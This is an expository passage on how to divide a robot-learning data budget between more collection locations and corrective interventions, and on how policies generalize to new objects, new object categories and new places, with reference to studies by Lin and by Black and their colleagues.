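Collecting data in 24 places instead of 30 lowers the estimated score by only about 0.01 and leaves eight hours for watching the robot and correcting it. That is enough time for 240 two-minute attempts, and the corrections would be worthwhile if they raised the score by more than 0.01. Going from 10 places to 4 would lower it by about 0.08. A team with few places should therefore visit more places first, and move on to corrections once each new place adds little to the score.

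The balance would be different for a task that needs more precision. Lin and colleagues suggest 50 demonstrations per place only for tasks about as hard as theirs, and *The Curse of Precision* (2026) treats variety and precision as largely separate reasons to collect data. Pushing a plug into a socket may take hundreds of demonstrations even in a single room.

### New objects and new backgrounds

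In the two tasks that Lin and colleagues studied most closely, robots generalized more easily to new objects than to new places. Training on only eight objects was enough to score above 0.8 on unfamiliar ones, while scores rose more slowly with the number of training places. But every new object was just another bottle or computer mouse, whereas a new place can change the lighting, background and clutter all at once.

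Unfamiliar kinds of objects are harder for robots to handle. When Black and colleagues asked their robots to pick up particular items, performance improved with the number of training locations, but more slowly for categories missing from the robot data. Removing the web data made performance on those categories significantly worse but made no significant difference to the household tasks overall. Web images can teach a model what a colander looks like, which helps it find the right item on a crowded counter.

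None of these studies separately measured how well policies handle difficult warehouse items such as clear bottles and bags of rice. Image editing can add such an item to a photograph, but it doesn't show how the item behaves when lifted, so someone still has to record what happens when the robot picks it up.
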